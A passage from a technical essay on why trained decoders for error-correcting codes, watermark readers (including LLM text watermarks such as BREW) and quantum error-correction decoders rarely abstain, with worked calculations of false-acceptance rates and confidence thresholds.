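The same construction for the 31-bit code with 64 codewords needs 992 connections. In the earlier example, eleven flips produced a string whose nearest codeword was wrong. The transmitted codeword has no ones, so its output for that string is 0. The output for the codeword with ones at positions 1 to 15 is the sum of nine values of +1 and six of −1, which is 3, and no other codeword scores more than 2. The network makes the same undetected error as the nearest-codeword decoder because it is the same decoder in another form.

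Training can bring a forced decoder's error rate down to the maximum-likelihood limit, but even at that limit the decoder never abstains.

Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues also describe a network that computes the exact probability of each message bit. It multiplies every codeword's total by 2/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. As the noise grows, this factor shrinks faster than the received numbers grow, so the codewords approach equal probability and every bit approaches 1/2. These probabilities reflect the loss of the signal exactly, but the last layer still compares each probability with 1/2 and outputs a bit.

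They also found that ordered statistics decoding, a designed method, outperformed ECCT and CrossMPT, and they seriously doubt that neural decoders are worthwhile for short and medium codes. Le Bidan and colleagues think that earlier results understate what such networks can do. They trained the same ECCT model four times as long on a 63-bit code, and its bit error rate at 6 dB fell to about a hundredth of what it had been. This disagreement doesn't matter for abstention, because ordered statistics decoding also always ends with a codeword. It takes the most reliable bits, works out the codeword that fits them, and tries again with a few of those bits changed.

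### Training inputs that are too clean

Choukroun and Wolf trained ECCT at signal-to-noise ratios from 3 to 7 dB and tested it from 4 to 6 dB. For a code in which half the bits carry the message, noise flips 7.9% of the hard decisions at 3 dB and 1.3% at 7 dB. Helvits and Nachmani trained with noise whose standard deviation was between 0.1 and 0.8, which flips at most 10.6% of bits. Pure noise differs from the transmitted word at half of all positions. Neither network was trained on anything close to that, so training did not determine its scores on pure noise.

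The magnitudes may even mislead the network. At a fixed noise level, a large magnitude means a reliable bit. But noise with a standard deviation of 3 flips about 37% of bits and also raises the average magnitude to about 2.5, compared with 1.05 at the noisiest end of ECCT's training for a half-rate code. A network that has seen only mild noise could treat these large numbers as strong evidence. (A receiver that rescales its signal to a constant level would remove some of this effect.)

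A narrow training range doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy. Le Bidan and colleagues trained each model at a single noise level and report that it generalised well around that level. The networks that Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues reviewed were trained only at 0 dB and also came close to maximum-likelihood performance at several noise levels. These results concern accuracy, not the scores on inputs from which nothing can be recovered.

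One can test whether the training range is at fault by retraining a copy of the network on inputs that range up to pure noise, then comparing both versions' scores on new noise. If only the copy's scores fall close to zero, the original range was too narrow. Both versions will still return a word every time if the hard decision stays in place, so wider training must be combined with a change to the output.

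### Falling back on what is usual

A generative decoder also contains a model of which messages are common. Its output can then look right even if it owes nothing to the input. Bayes' rule shows how this happens. For a damaged input x and a possible message m,

$$P(m \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(x \mid m')\,P(m')}.$$

P(m) is the prior, the probability of message m before seeing the input. P(x | m) is the probability that m would produce input x. The result, P(m | x), is the posterior. If the corruption is so heavy that every message would produce x with the same probability, P(x | m) cancels and the posterior equals the prior.

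Suppose 90% of callers' messages say they will arrive "at nine" and 10% say "at five". One caller says "five" on a bad line. The table shows how the posterior changes as the recording gets worse.

| How much better the sound fits "five" than "nine" | Probability of "five" | Probability of "nine" | Most probable transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99.1% | 0.9% | "at five" |
| 10 times | 52.6% | 47.4% | "at five" |
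| 3 times | 25% | 75% | "at nine" |
| No difference | 10% | 90% | "at nine" |

Every transcript in the table is fluent, and a reader couldn't tell the first row from the last by the wording. The probability of the chosen answer doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. It falls at first, but rises from 75% to 90% between the third row and the fourth, even though the evidence has disappeared. The decoder's confidence in the last row is justified in that "nine" is right for nine callers in ten. But the decoder would give every caller the same transcript, including those who said "five", for whom it would be wrong.

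A speech recogniser chooses among far more sentences, but the arithmetic is the same, which helps explain how it can produce a plausible sentence from silence.

Error-correcting codes usually behave differently because their messages are equally likely. With 64 codewords and no evidence, each has a posterior of 1.6%, so low confidence does reveal the problem if the decoder calculates it correctly. Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion*, treat decoding as sampling from the posterior. They point out that the posterior is typically concentrated on one codeword, so sampling and choosing the most probable codeword give nearly the same result. At 4 dB, their network's cross-entropy for a whole 128-bit polar codeword was 0.38 bits, equivalent to giving the true codeword a probability of about 77%. If none of the signal survived, the lowest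 possible cross-entropy would be 64 bits, one for each message bit. A sample would then be a random codeword and would usually change from one run to the next.

A tester can check for this cause by comparing the probability of an answer given the damaged input with its probability given an input that carries no message. In the first row of the table, the sound raises the probability of "five" from 10% to 99.1%. In the last row, it leaves "nine" at 90%. In the third row, it lowers "nine" from 90% to 75%, but the decoder still returns "nine". If the decoder's probabilities aren't available, a tester can damage recordings of different messages equally and see whether the transcripts still differ. The recordings should include enough rare messages, because a decoder that ignores its input can score well on common ones.

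### What a parity check can expose

ECCT decides each bit separately, so it can output any of the 2ⁿ strings, not just the 2ᵏ codewords. It can output a non-codeword even if all its probabilities are exact. For example, suppose a three-bit code has the codewords 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the receiver gets 111 at a flip rate of 20%. The last three codewords each have a probability of about 32.7%, and 000 has about 2%. Each bit is 1 in two of the three likely codewords, so its probability of being 1 is about 65%. The best decision for each bit is therefore 1, and the decoder outputs 111, which isn't a codeword.

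Le Bidan and colleagues trace this to the loss, which scores each of the n bits separately, without accounting for how the code links them. Networks trained this way tend to have good bit error rates but do less well on the share of words they get completely right.

Running the parity checks on the output exposes such words, but not a wrong codeword, which passes every check as the right one does. *Separate Source Channel Coding Is Still What You Need* (2025) describes an all-zero syndrome as ensuring that the received signal is undistorted, but noise can turn one codeword into another. Wrong codewords are rare in raw input. A random string passes all the checks of a 63-bit code with 51 message bits once in 4,096 tries, and those of the 31-bit code with 64 codewords once in about 34 million. They are much more common in a decoder's output, because decoding moves strings towards codewords.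 The bounded-distance decoder for that 31-bit code turned 10.6% of pure-noise inputs into valid codewords.

Some decoders return a word even after detecting that their output is invalid. Le Bidan and colleagues improve accuracy by running the network on several rearranged copies of the input. If any results are valid codewords, they return the most likely of these. Usually none are, so they average the scores and return the resulting word.

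De Boni Rovella and Benammar (2024), in *Improved Syndrome-based Neural Decoder for Linear Block Codes*, eliminate invalid words by training their network to predict which of the k message bits to flip, since every k-bit string is a valid message. This substantially reduced the share of wrong messages on two polar codes. But re-encoding the message always gives a valid codeword, so a parity check on the result can no longer reveal a failure.

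Park, Park and colleagues found that ECCT can also fail on inputs that a bounded-distance decoder would correct, and sometimes adds errors to them. They placed a bounded-distance decoder before and after the network. On a 63-bit code with 45 message bits at 4 dB, this cut the share of wrongly decoded words from 6.4% to 2.9%, and training with a loss designed for the combination cut it to 2.3%. Their derivation assumes that the first decoder leaves every input with more than three errors to the network. In practice it would decode some of these inputs to a wrong codeword, since about 16% of all 63-bit strings are within three bits of a codeword.

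### Decoders that check parity while they work

Many decoders improve their answer over several rounds and run the parity checks after each. *When to Stop?* (2026) uses a series of designed decoders that stop as soon as every check passes or they reach a fixed maximum number of rounds. Some systems save time by running only some of the checks, but *Minimum distances of LDPC codes in 5G standard* (2026) rates the full set as the most reliable against undetected errors. *Syndrome-Flow Consistency Model Achieves One-step Denoising Error Correction Codes* (2025) trains a network to decode in a single step, which leaves no intermediate results to check.

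A decoder that stops early has found a valid word, so stopping early is not abstention. Whether a decoder abstains depends on what it does when it reaches the limit without finding one.

In *Denoising Diffusion Error Correction Codes* (2022), Choukroun and Wolf turned ECCT into such an iterative decoder. It counts the failed checks in every round to estimate the remaining noise. This count could also trigger an abstention, but if it hasn't reached zero after n − k rounds, the decoder returns its current bits without rerunning the checks after the last change. Helvits and Nachmani's decoder, which they usually limited to ten steps, also returns its current hard decisions at the limit.

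| Decoder | Stops early when | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choukroun and Wolf, diffusion version | all parity checks pass | returns its current bits |
| Helvits and Nachmani | all parity checks pass | returns its current bits |
| Aharoni and Pfister, single path | all parity checks pass | returns the word it has filled in |
| *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (2026) | its correction explains every check result | keeps an earlier correction, but the case counts as unresolved |

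The quantum decoder comes closest to abstaining. It repeatedly applies the same network to the check results its correction leaves unexplained, then searches for alternatives. If the search fails, it keeps the correction from the first stage. Software that uses this correction could discard the run if it also receives the unresolved status, but otherwise it would treat the correction like any other.

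Aharoni and Pfister's main decoder follows several paths at once. It starts with every bit hidden and fills the bits in while the received signal stays fixed. When a first attempt fails the parity checks, it tries both values of the least certain bit, drops any path that contradicts a check, and completes the rest. If any of the completed words are valid, it returns the valid one closest to the received signal. Otherwise, it goes back, splits the paths again and tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

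This search lowered the error rate in every reported test. Under much heavier corruption, it could also make failures harder to detect, because each additional path is another chance to reach a valid but wrong codeword. Longer lists had this effect for the decoders with an 11-bit checksum.

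## Checking a trained decoder's output against a code

Unlike the networks in the previous section, a hybrid decoder leaves error correction to a designed code. A trained network reads a string of bits from the damaged input, and a bounded-distance decoder then either corrects the string to a codeword or abstains. The network handles the pixels or sound, for which nobody has an exact model of the damage, while the code limits which strings count as a message. This limit matters more for watermark readers than for most decoders, because many of the images they check never carried a watermark.

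### One identifier from embedding to decoding

C2PA, a standard for recording where media come from, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a file. Re-encoding the file or taking a screenshot removes the record. A watermark in the pixels can carry an identifier that lets anyone with a copy look the record up again. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, compared openly available watermarks for this purpose. One of them is TrustMark, which in the mode they used works like this:

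1. The publisher chooses a 61-bit identifier for the image.
2. A BCH encoder adds 35 parity bits, and the software adds four bits for the version, making 100 in total.
3. A network hides the 100 bits in the image as a faint pattern.
4. Someone compresses, resizes or crops the image.
5. A second network reads 100 bits from the damaged copy.
6. The BCH decoder corrects up to five wrong bits and returns the identifier, or reports a failure.

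After JPEG compression at quality 75, the variant TrustMark-Q read 99.9% of the bits correctly at its default strength, and the code recovered the exact identifier from all 85 test images. When the benchmark cropped images to 70% of their width and height, TrustMark read only about 60% of the bits correctly. That leaves about 40 bits wrong, far more than the code can correct, so the decoder should abstain. Averaged over the benchmark's 14 kinds of damage, TrustMark-Q recovered the identifier 85.2% of the time, close to the 85.7% (12/14) expected if it failed only on the two tightest crops.

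PixelSeal, another watermark in the benchmark, carries 256 bits without an error-correcting code. At a fairly low strength, 98.8% of its bits were read correctly after the same compression, but the whole string was correct for only 31.8% of images. The string alone doesn't show whether it was read correctly, because any 256 bits could be an identifier.

### False acceptances by TrustMark

To measure false acceptance, Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the decoders on the 85 images without a watermark. They decoded four versions of each image: the original, a JPEG-compressed copy, a half-size copy, and a copy cropped to 70%. TrustMark's own detector reports a watermark whenever the BCH decoder finds a codeword.

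| TrustMark variant | Decodes falsely accepted | Images falsely accepted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 of 340 (2.1%) | 5 of 85 (5.9%) |
| Q | 9 of 340 (2.6%) | 8 of 85 (9.4%) |
| B | 13 of 340 (3.8%) | 10 of 85 (11.8%) |
| C | 15 of 340 (4.4%) | 13 of 85 (15.3%) |

The paper's headline range of 5.9 to 15.3% is the share of images that failed in at least one of four decodes. The failure rate per decode is 2.1 to 4.4%.

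The paper explains these failures by the density of the code: a random string has a non-negligible chance of lying within the correction radius of some codeword. But the noise-acceptance formula gives a much lower rate. The code covers 96 bits (61 of payload and 35 of parity), and 64,593,561 strings lie within five flips of each codeword. Random bits should therefore pass with probability

$$\frac{2^{61} \times 64{,}593{,}561}{2^{96}} \approx 0.19\%.$$

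That is fewer than one false acceptance in 340 decodes, while the four variants had between 7 and 15. Codeword density accounts for less than a tenth of the measured rate.

The gap may exist because the network's output on unmarked images isn't random. The rate varied with content, reaching three of eight images among the high-dynamic-range panoramas, though eight images are too few to show much. If certain images produced strings close to a codeword, their four versions should tend to fail together, but they mostly didn't. The 44 false acceptances came from 36 different pairings of an image with a variant, and independent failures at the same rates would have given about 42 pairings.

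Another possible explanation is that the decoder uses the version bits to choose between codes of different strengths, so random version bits sometimes select a weaker code. A code that corrects three errors in the same 96 bits with only 21 parity bits would accept 7.0% of random strings. Selecting it a quarter of the time would by itself produce a false acceptance rate of about 1.8%, close to the lower end of the measured range. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by logging the raw bits and the selected code for every false acceptance.

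The harm from a false acceptance depends on how a platform uses the decoder's output. A platform that labels an image as watermarked whenever the decoder finds a codeword will mislabel several percent of unmarked images, but one that looks up the identifier will rarely find a match for a false one. If false identifiers are spread evenly over the 2⁶¹ possible ones, the chance that one matches any of a million registered identifiers is about 4 in 10 trillion.

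### Testing for one expected payload

A verifier often has a particular payload in mind, for example because a customer claims that an image is theirs. It can then skip error correction and count how many of the n bits agree with that payload. If the bits from an unmarked image are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that at least k of them agree is

$$P_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\,2^{-n}.$$

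Kazempourradi and colleagues set k, the required number of matching bits, to the smallest value that would be reached by chance at most once in a million tries. That is 74 of 100 bits for TrustMark and 167 of 256 for PixelSeal. The test can't be used for AudioSeal and WavMark, two audio watermarks in the benchmark, because their payloads are only 16 bits long and even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

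For TrustMark, the expected-payload test accepts random noise less often than the BCH decoder does, even though it allows 26 wrong bits out of 100 and the decoder corrects only five. Both accept strings within a set distance of a valid one, but the test can use a larger distance because it has only one valid string, while the BCH code has 2⁶¹. In the benchmark, with TrustMark-P at reduced strength, the code recovered the exact identifier from 84.7% of images after JPEG compression, while every image passed the expected-payload test.

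No unmarked image passed the test for its own payload with any of the image watermarks. The most matches any TrustMark variant reached in comparisons with 50 unrelated payloads was 71, three short of the threshold. These results can't confirm a rate of one in a million, because with no failures in 85 images, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 4.2%. Bringing it below one in a thousand would take 3,688 images without a failure.

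The comparisons with unrelated payloads are also weak evidence that the network's bits are random. A randomly chosen payload agrees with about half of any fixed string, so the number of matches would follow the same distribution even if the network returned identical bits for every unmarked image. For the same reason, the test doesn't need the network's output to be random, provided that the publisher assigns payloads at random. (This is only approximately true for TrustMark, where the payload determines the parity bits.)

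The test can confirm an identifier but is poor at finding an unknown one. If the verifier tries every payload in a registry, each attempt can raise the chance of a false match by up to one in a million. That chance is at most 1% with 10,000 payloads, but with a million there is no guarantee. Correcting the string first and then looking up the identifier scales much better but tolerates less damage.

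An input close to the threshold could also pass on one computer and fail on another. The benchmark decoded the same 13 files on two types of processor, and in two files, one or two of the 256 bits came out differently. The networks produced almost exactly the same output when given the same pixels. The difference came from the software that converts the video's colours before it reaches the network.

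### Accepting one codeword instead of 64

*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents BREW, which combines error correction with an expected-payload test. BREW watermarks text from a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a list for 0 and a list for 1, with a new division for each block. As the model writes, BREW raises the scores of tokens on the list for the next bit.

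By default, each block of 31 tokens represents a codeword of the 31-bit code with 64 codewords from the earlier example. With evenly balanced lists and a score increase of 3, the model still picks 4.7% of tokens from the wrong list.

To read the watermark, BREW looks up which list each token is on. No network is involved at this stage. It then does the following:

1. It decodes each block and returns None if no codeword lies within seven bits.
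2. It takes the message that most of the decoded blocks agree on.
3. It works out which codeword that message should have produced in each block. The key changes the codeword from block to block, so there is exactly one right answer for each.
4. It counts the blocks that decode to their designated codeword. By default, one is enough to declare a watermark.

Inserting or deleting words shifts the block boundaries, so the detector can repeat all this for shifts of up to five tokens in either direction and keep the best result.

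Designating a codeword means that random bits have to land in one particular ball instead of any of 2ᵏ equally large ones, so the noise-acceptance rate is divided by 2ᵏ. With 64 codewords, it falls from 10.6% to 0.17% per block. A text with M blocks has M chances, and with p as the rate per block, the false acceptance rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. The calculation agrees well with what Kim and colleagues measured on unedited text without a watermark:

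| Text length | Blocks | Any codeword: calculated | Any codeword: measured | Designated codeword: calculated | Designated codeword: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 6 | 49% | 48–52% | 1.0% | 1.1–1.3% |
| 500 tokens | 16 | 83% | 82–86% | 2.6% | 1.9–8.7% |

The calculation for the designated codeword assumes that the verifier knows the message beforehand, but in the procedure above, the detector estimates the message from the text. If a single block of an unmarked text decodes by accident, its message is the only one in the vote, so the block matches the codeword derived from its own message. With a threshold of one match, the false acceptance rate would again be 49%, not 1%. The measured rates therefore suggest that the experiments tested a message known in advance. The paper's bound for an unknown message includes an extra factor of 2ᵏ, which exactly cancels the benefit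 of designating a codeword.

Requiring two blocks to decode to the same message makes false acceptances rare. Two random blocks do so with probability 0.106²/64, or 0.018%. A text of six blocks has 15 pairs, so the chance of a match is about 0.27% before any search over shifts. In the paper's tests with 10% of words replaced by synonyms that split into more tokens, this requirement reduced false acceptances from 11.0% to 0.5%, but it also reduced detection from 81.5% to 55.0%. When the synonyms split into fewer tokens, false acceptances fell from 12.5% to 0.5% and detection stayed at 100%.

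The search over shifts has a cost even when the message is known, since 11 shifts give a random block 11 chances to match. The choice of code then matters a great deal, as tests on 200 tokens with 10% insertion-like substitution show:

| Code | Blocks | Watermarked texts detected | False acceptances: measured | False acceptances: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits, t = 3 | 13 | 100% | 93.0% | 92% |
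| 31 bits, t = 7 | 6 | 71.0% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| 63 bits, t = 15 | 3 | 30.5% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

Longer blocks reject noise better, but an insertion is more likely to fall inside one and misalign the rest of it.

### Why a threshold did not rescue the earlier extractor

In its headline result, on 200-token texts with 10% synonym substitution, BREW detected 96.5% of watermarked texts and falsely accepted 2% of unmarked ones. An earlier method by Qu and colleagues, which uses a Reed-Solomon code, detected about 97% of watermarked texts in Kim and colleagues' reproduction but also accepted more than 90% of unmarked ones. It was built to extract a message and returns the nearest codeword even if there is no message.

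Rejecting weak results barely helped the earlier method. When Kim and colleagues varied the rejection threshold over its whole range, detections and false acceptances fell together, staying close to the diagonal line that random guessing would produce. A threshold can only help if watermarked texts tend to score higher than unmarked ones, and the two had nearly the same scores. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which turns accumulated noise into valid codewords, and to the loss of alignment when edits change the number of tokens.

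This explanation seems incomplete, because the method did just as badly when every synonym had the same number of tokens as the original. If a watermark is readable at all, the bits of a marked text should be closer to the right codeword than random bits are to their nearest codeword, so a score based on that distance should at least partly separate marked text from random bits. The near-diagonal result may be due more to the score or the reproduction than to extractors in general. The comparison within BREW is better evidence, because it uses the same code and changes only which codewords count as valid.

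(One of the paper's other comparisons is puzzling. A variant that searches 11 shifts and accepts any codeword had a false acceptance rate of only 14%. The unshifted text alone should already give about 49%.)

BREW gives up capacity for reliability. Kim and colleagues put the loss at up to six bits per block, because each block must match one designated codeword rather than any of 64. A 200-token text has six blocks, which can hold 36 message bits if each block carries its own, but only six bits, enough to distinguish 64 users or model versions, if they all repeat the same message. A longer message can be split across groups of blocks, but then fewer blocks confirm each part.

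### Searching beyond the radius

BREW cannot recover a block with eight wrong bits, even if the detector knows which codeword to look for. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) recovers some of these blocks by taking into account which bits are unreliable. It normally adjusts the token scores so that the right list has a fixed total probability, p\*. It skips positions where the language model is almost certain of the next token, because forcing p\* there would distort the text. The detector treats skipped positions as missing bits, and it needs access to the language model or an equivalent one to identify them.

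The detector then flips small sets of the least reliable bits and runs the BCH decoder on each version. It accepts a block only if one version decodes to the designated codeword and that codeword's score is high enough. The score adds ln(p\*/(1 − p\*)) for each bit that agrees with the codeword, subtracts it for each bit that disagrees, and skips missing bits. Because the remaining bits all have equal weight, scoring a block this way is the same as applying the expected-payload test to that block alone.

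In the CORE-BREW paper's own tests, the method generally detected more edited watermarks than BREW and kept false acceptances low. The paper acknowledges, however, that its rule may accept more strings than BREW's. Suppose the detector tries all combinations of three bits in a block. Errors in those three positions no longer matter, so a random block passes if at most seven of the other 28 bits are wrong. The probability is 0.63%, almost four times BREW's 0.17%. A higher score threshold can offset this increase. If no bits are missing and the threshold requires 24 of the 31 bits to agree, the rule is the same as BREW's. A lower threshold recovers more blocks but also accepts more noise.

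Chase decoding, the technique of flipping unreliable bits, dates from 1972. Beheshti and Xu (2026) apply it to images in *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping*. They convert an image into the internal representation of a pretrained diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) and set the signs of selected numbers there to encode a 32-bit user ID. They first turn the ID into a 63-bit BCH codeword, then store five copies of each bit. To recover a bit, they add up its five values. The sign of the total gives the bit, and the size of the total shows how reliable the bit is.

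The BCH code corrects up to five errors. The Chase step takes the seven least reliable bits, tries all 128 ways of flipping them, and runs the BCH decoder on each result. In the best case, it corrects 12 errors, seven by flipping and five with the code. Beheshti and Xu report that their decoding pipeline of a weighted vote, BCH and Chase decoding raised extraction accuracy from 81.8% to 91.7% on images that had passed through a noisy diffusion process.

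For random bits, Chase decoding increases false acceptance because more strings decode to each codeword. Plain BCH decoding reaches a given codeword from 7.67 million strings. With Chase decoding, errors in the seven chosen positions don't count, so the number of strings is 2⁷ times the number of ways to have at most five errors in the other 56 positions. This gives about 540 million strings, 70 times as many as with plain BCH decoding.

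| What the detector accepts | Plain BCH decoding | With Chase decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Any codeword | 5.7% of random strings | about 98% |
| One user's codeword | 8 in 10 trillion | at most 6 in 100 billion |

A random string now has, on average, four codewords close enough for the decoder to find, so it almost always finds one (98% of the time, if the codewords are spread out like those of a random code). Finding a codeword is therefore no longer evidence of a watermark for this decoder.

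The last step of Beheshti and Xu's detector protects it against false matches by comparing the decoded ID with that of a particular user. The detector repeats the decoding for each candidate, using that user's secret key to locate the bits. Even with a million candidates, the chance that a random input matches any of them is at most 0.006%. Chase decoding is therefore acceptable here, but the same decoder would be nearly useless for deciding whether an image has a watermark at all.

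Comparing IDs doesn't help against forgery, since an attacker who copies a watermark to another image also copies a valid ID. Beheshti and Xu therefore add an optional 16-bit fingerprint of the original image to the message. The detector recomputes the fingerprint from the image it receives and rejects the watermark if the two don't match. A version based on perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints, caught 88.2% of 500 forgeries, and a cryptographic version caught 98.8%.

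### Class labels as codewords

A code can also check a classifier's output, with the class label as the message. Fentham, Parker and Ryan did this in 2023 with RMAggNet, which gives every class its own codeword from a Reed-Muller code. It trains a separate network for each bit position to predict whether the input belongs to one of the classes whose codeword has a 1 there. The predictions form a string of bits. If the string is close enough to a class's codeword, the classifier returns that class, even if some of the networks were wrong. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

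For example, a 16-bit Reed-Muller code has 32 codewords and corrects three errors. A classifier using this code has 16 networks, one per bit, and up to three can be wrong without changing the result. With ten classes, 22 codewords are unassigned, so the classifier can also reject strings that decode to them. If the networks answered at random, the classifier would accept 10.6% of inputs, compared with 34% if all 32 codewords were assigned to classes. Leaving codewords unassigned reduces false acceptance in the same way as designating one codeword in BREW, but to a lesser degree.

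These percentages assume that the networks err independently. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share weaknesses, so a change to an image that causes an error in one may cause errors in several others. If five of the answers flip together, the string can move from the right codeword into the ball around another class's codeword. Anyone testing such a classifier should therefore count how many bits are wrong on each input, as well as how often each bit is wrong.

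## Discarding answers by the decoder's own confidence

Many trained decoders have no code to check their output against, or they produce output that satisfies the code automatically. Software can still withhold every answer with a low confidence score, but how well this works depends on whether the wrong answers are the ones that get low scores.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

An engineer with a trained decoder needs a set of damaged inputs whose messages are known and that played no part in training. The procedure is:

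1. Run the decoder on every held-out input, and record its answer, its confidence score and whether the answer is right.
2. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
3. At each position in the list, calculate the coverage and selective risk that would result from keeping only the answers down to that point. A plot of one against the other is the risk-coverage curve.
4. Find the largest coverage with an acceptable selective risk, and use the score at that position as the threshold.
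5. Measure both quantities again on fresh data.

Suppose a decoder gets 100 of 1,000 held-out inputs wrong:

| Lowest score accepted | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 52 | 90% | 5.8% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 15 | 75% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% |

If the user can tolerate a selective risk of 2%, the threshold is 0.80. A perfect confidence score would rank all 100 errors below every correct answer, so the risk would reach zero at 90% coverage. If the score were unrelated to the errors, the risk would stay near 10% at every coverage. The fifth step guards against a threshold that meets the 2% target by chance, since 15 errors in 750 answers are compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

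Designed decoders also have such curves. A bounded-distance decoder's score is the distance to the nearest codeword, and changing the decoding radius moves the decoder along its curve.

### Probability, margin and agreement

The simplest score is the largest output probability. Another is the margin between the two most probable messages. With two messages, both scores rank the answers identically, because the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the larger probability. With more messages they can disagree. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.50 and its runner-up 0.49, while another has 0.40 and twelve alternatives at 0.05 each. If these probabilities are exact, the first answer is more likely to be right, but the second has the larger margin.

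A decoder can calculate the margin even when it can't add up the probabilities of all messages. The margin is the ratio between the probabilities of the two best candidates, which doesn't depend on that total, so the decoder only needs to find those two.

Agreement between networks can serve as a confidence score without any probabilities. An engineer trains, say, five networks from different random starting points and uses the share that return the same message as the score. This takes five times as much computation as using one network, and the score is coarse. When all five networks agree, it can't distinguish answers that are wrong once in a thousand times from answers that are wrong once in a million. Networks trained on the same data may also make the same mistake. For example, if they all return the most common message when the input is noise, that answer gets the highest possible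 score.

### Calibration is not ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers, so that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Calibration alone isn't enough for abstention. The decoder described earlier, which transcribes every unintelligible call as "at nine", is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every transcript the same score, so no threshold can separate the wrong transcripts from the right ones.

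Badly calibrated scores can still separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. If a decoder gives a score of 0.60 to answers that are right 99.9% of the time and 0.55 to answers that are right 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.58 separates the two groups exactly, even though both scores are far below the actual accuracy.

Engineers often recalibrate a network by replacing each score with how often answers with that score were correct on held-out data. If the scores stay in the same order, the risk-coverage curve doesn't change, so recalibration can't fix scores that rank errors badly. But it does let engineers choose a threshold by its error rate, since with calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.99, at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong on average.

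### Quantum error correction as a test case

A quantum code spreads one or more logical qubits over many physical ones. Measuring the physical qubits directly would destroy the stored state, so the hardware measures parity checks on small groups of them, usually over several rounds. The decoder uses the results, called the syndrome, to infer whether errors have flipped the logical qubit. The logical error rate is the share of runs in which the decoder is wrong. Abstaining, also called post-selection, means discarding the run. Simulators can produce millions of runs with known answers, so quantum decoders are convenient for studying confidence thresholds.

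The smallest example uses three qubits and protects only against bit flips. One check compares qubits 1 and 2, and another compares qubits 2 and 3. Flipping all three qubits changes the logical value without failing either check. Every syndrome therefore has two explanations, and the decoder has to choose between them. If each qubit flips with a probability of 10%, the possibilities are:

| Syndrome | How often | Likelier explanation | Other explanation | Confidence |
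|---|---|---|---|---|
| both checks pass | 73% | no flips (72.9%) | three flips (0.1%) | 99.86% |
| each of the three other results | 9% | one flip (8.1%) | two flips (0.9%) | 90% |

The decoder is wrong in 2.8% of runs when it always answers. With a threshold of 0.95, it answers only when both checks pass, which happens in 73% of runs. Of those answers, 0.14% are wrong, a 20-fold reduction in the error rate.

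### A graph network with a threshold of 0.99

Astolfi and Pupillo (2026), in *A Code-Agnostic Graph Neural Network Decoder from the Detection Error Model*, apply the same idea to larger codes. Their network takes as input a list of every fault that the noise model allows, with its probability, the checks it would trip and the logical values it would flip. It treats faults, checks and logical values as nodes of a graph, passes information along the edges, and outputs the probability that each logical value has flipped. They trained a separate network for each code on freshly simulated runs, at noise levels from very low up to about the point where larger codes stop helping.

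The main tests use the surface code, which stores one logical qubit in a d × d grid of physical qubits. At least d of these must have errors to flip the logical qubit without triggering a check. Under the kind of noise described below, the network made 16 to 24% fewer logical errors than a strong matching decoder, even without discarding any answers.

For post-selection, the confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, flipped or not flipped. If a code has several logical qubits, the least certain one determines the score. At a threshold of 0.99 and a physical error rate of 1.5%, the logical error rate among accepted surface-code runs fell by a factor of 14 to 40. The network kept 67% of runs at distance 3, more than 93% from distance 5 upwards and 99.6% at distance 9. (The abstract's summary, an improvement of more than ten times with over 90% of runs kept, therefore doesn't hold for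 the smallest code.)

These figures almost certainly use the noise model that Astolfi and Pupillo call phenomenological, though they don't name it next to the figures. They trained the distance-9 network only on that model, and 1.5% is about twice the noise level at which the surface code stops working under their more realistic circuit-level model. In phenomenological noise, each data qubit suffers a random error with probability p in every round, and each check result is misread with the same probability. Gates and resets are perfect, and the number of rounds equals the distance.

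The network mostly discarded runs with many faults, but the number of faults can't fully explain which runs it discarded. At distance 9, an average run has about eleven data-qubit errors (81 qubits × 9 rounds × 1.5%) and about as many misread checks, yet nearly every run passes. Faults that lie far apart are easy to correct one by one, while a chain of neighbouring faults can have two plausible explanations with opposite logical effects. Discarding every run with a failed check, as in the three-qubit example, would leave almost no runs at this size.

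The paper also describes d faults as the minimum for a logical failure, but that is the minimum for a failure that triggers no check. A decoder can choose the wrong explanation after only (d + 1)/2 faults, as it does after two flips in the three-qubit code.

For codes with several logical qubits, a threshold of 0.99 can allow a failure rate above 1%. Astolfi and Pupillo also tested codes with four and nine logical qubits, counting a run as a failure if any of them was wrong. If each logical qubit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 4% or 9%. A single score for the whole set, like the block probabilities used for classical codes, would avoid this.

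### Why the exact posterior gives the best curve

Seip, Colmenarez and colleagues (2026) say in *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds* that a user who can discard only a certain share of runs should discard those with the lowest maximum-likelihood posterior.

Let λ stand for the logical effect of the errors, and let p(λ | s) be its probability given the syndrome s. This posterior adds up the probabilities of all error patterns that fit the syndrome and have the effect λ. The maximum-likelihood decoder chooses the most probable effect, so it is right with probability

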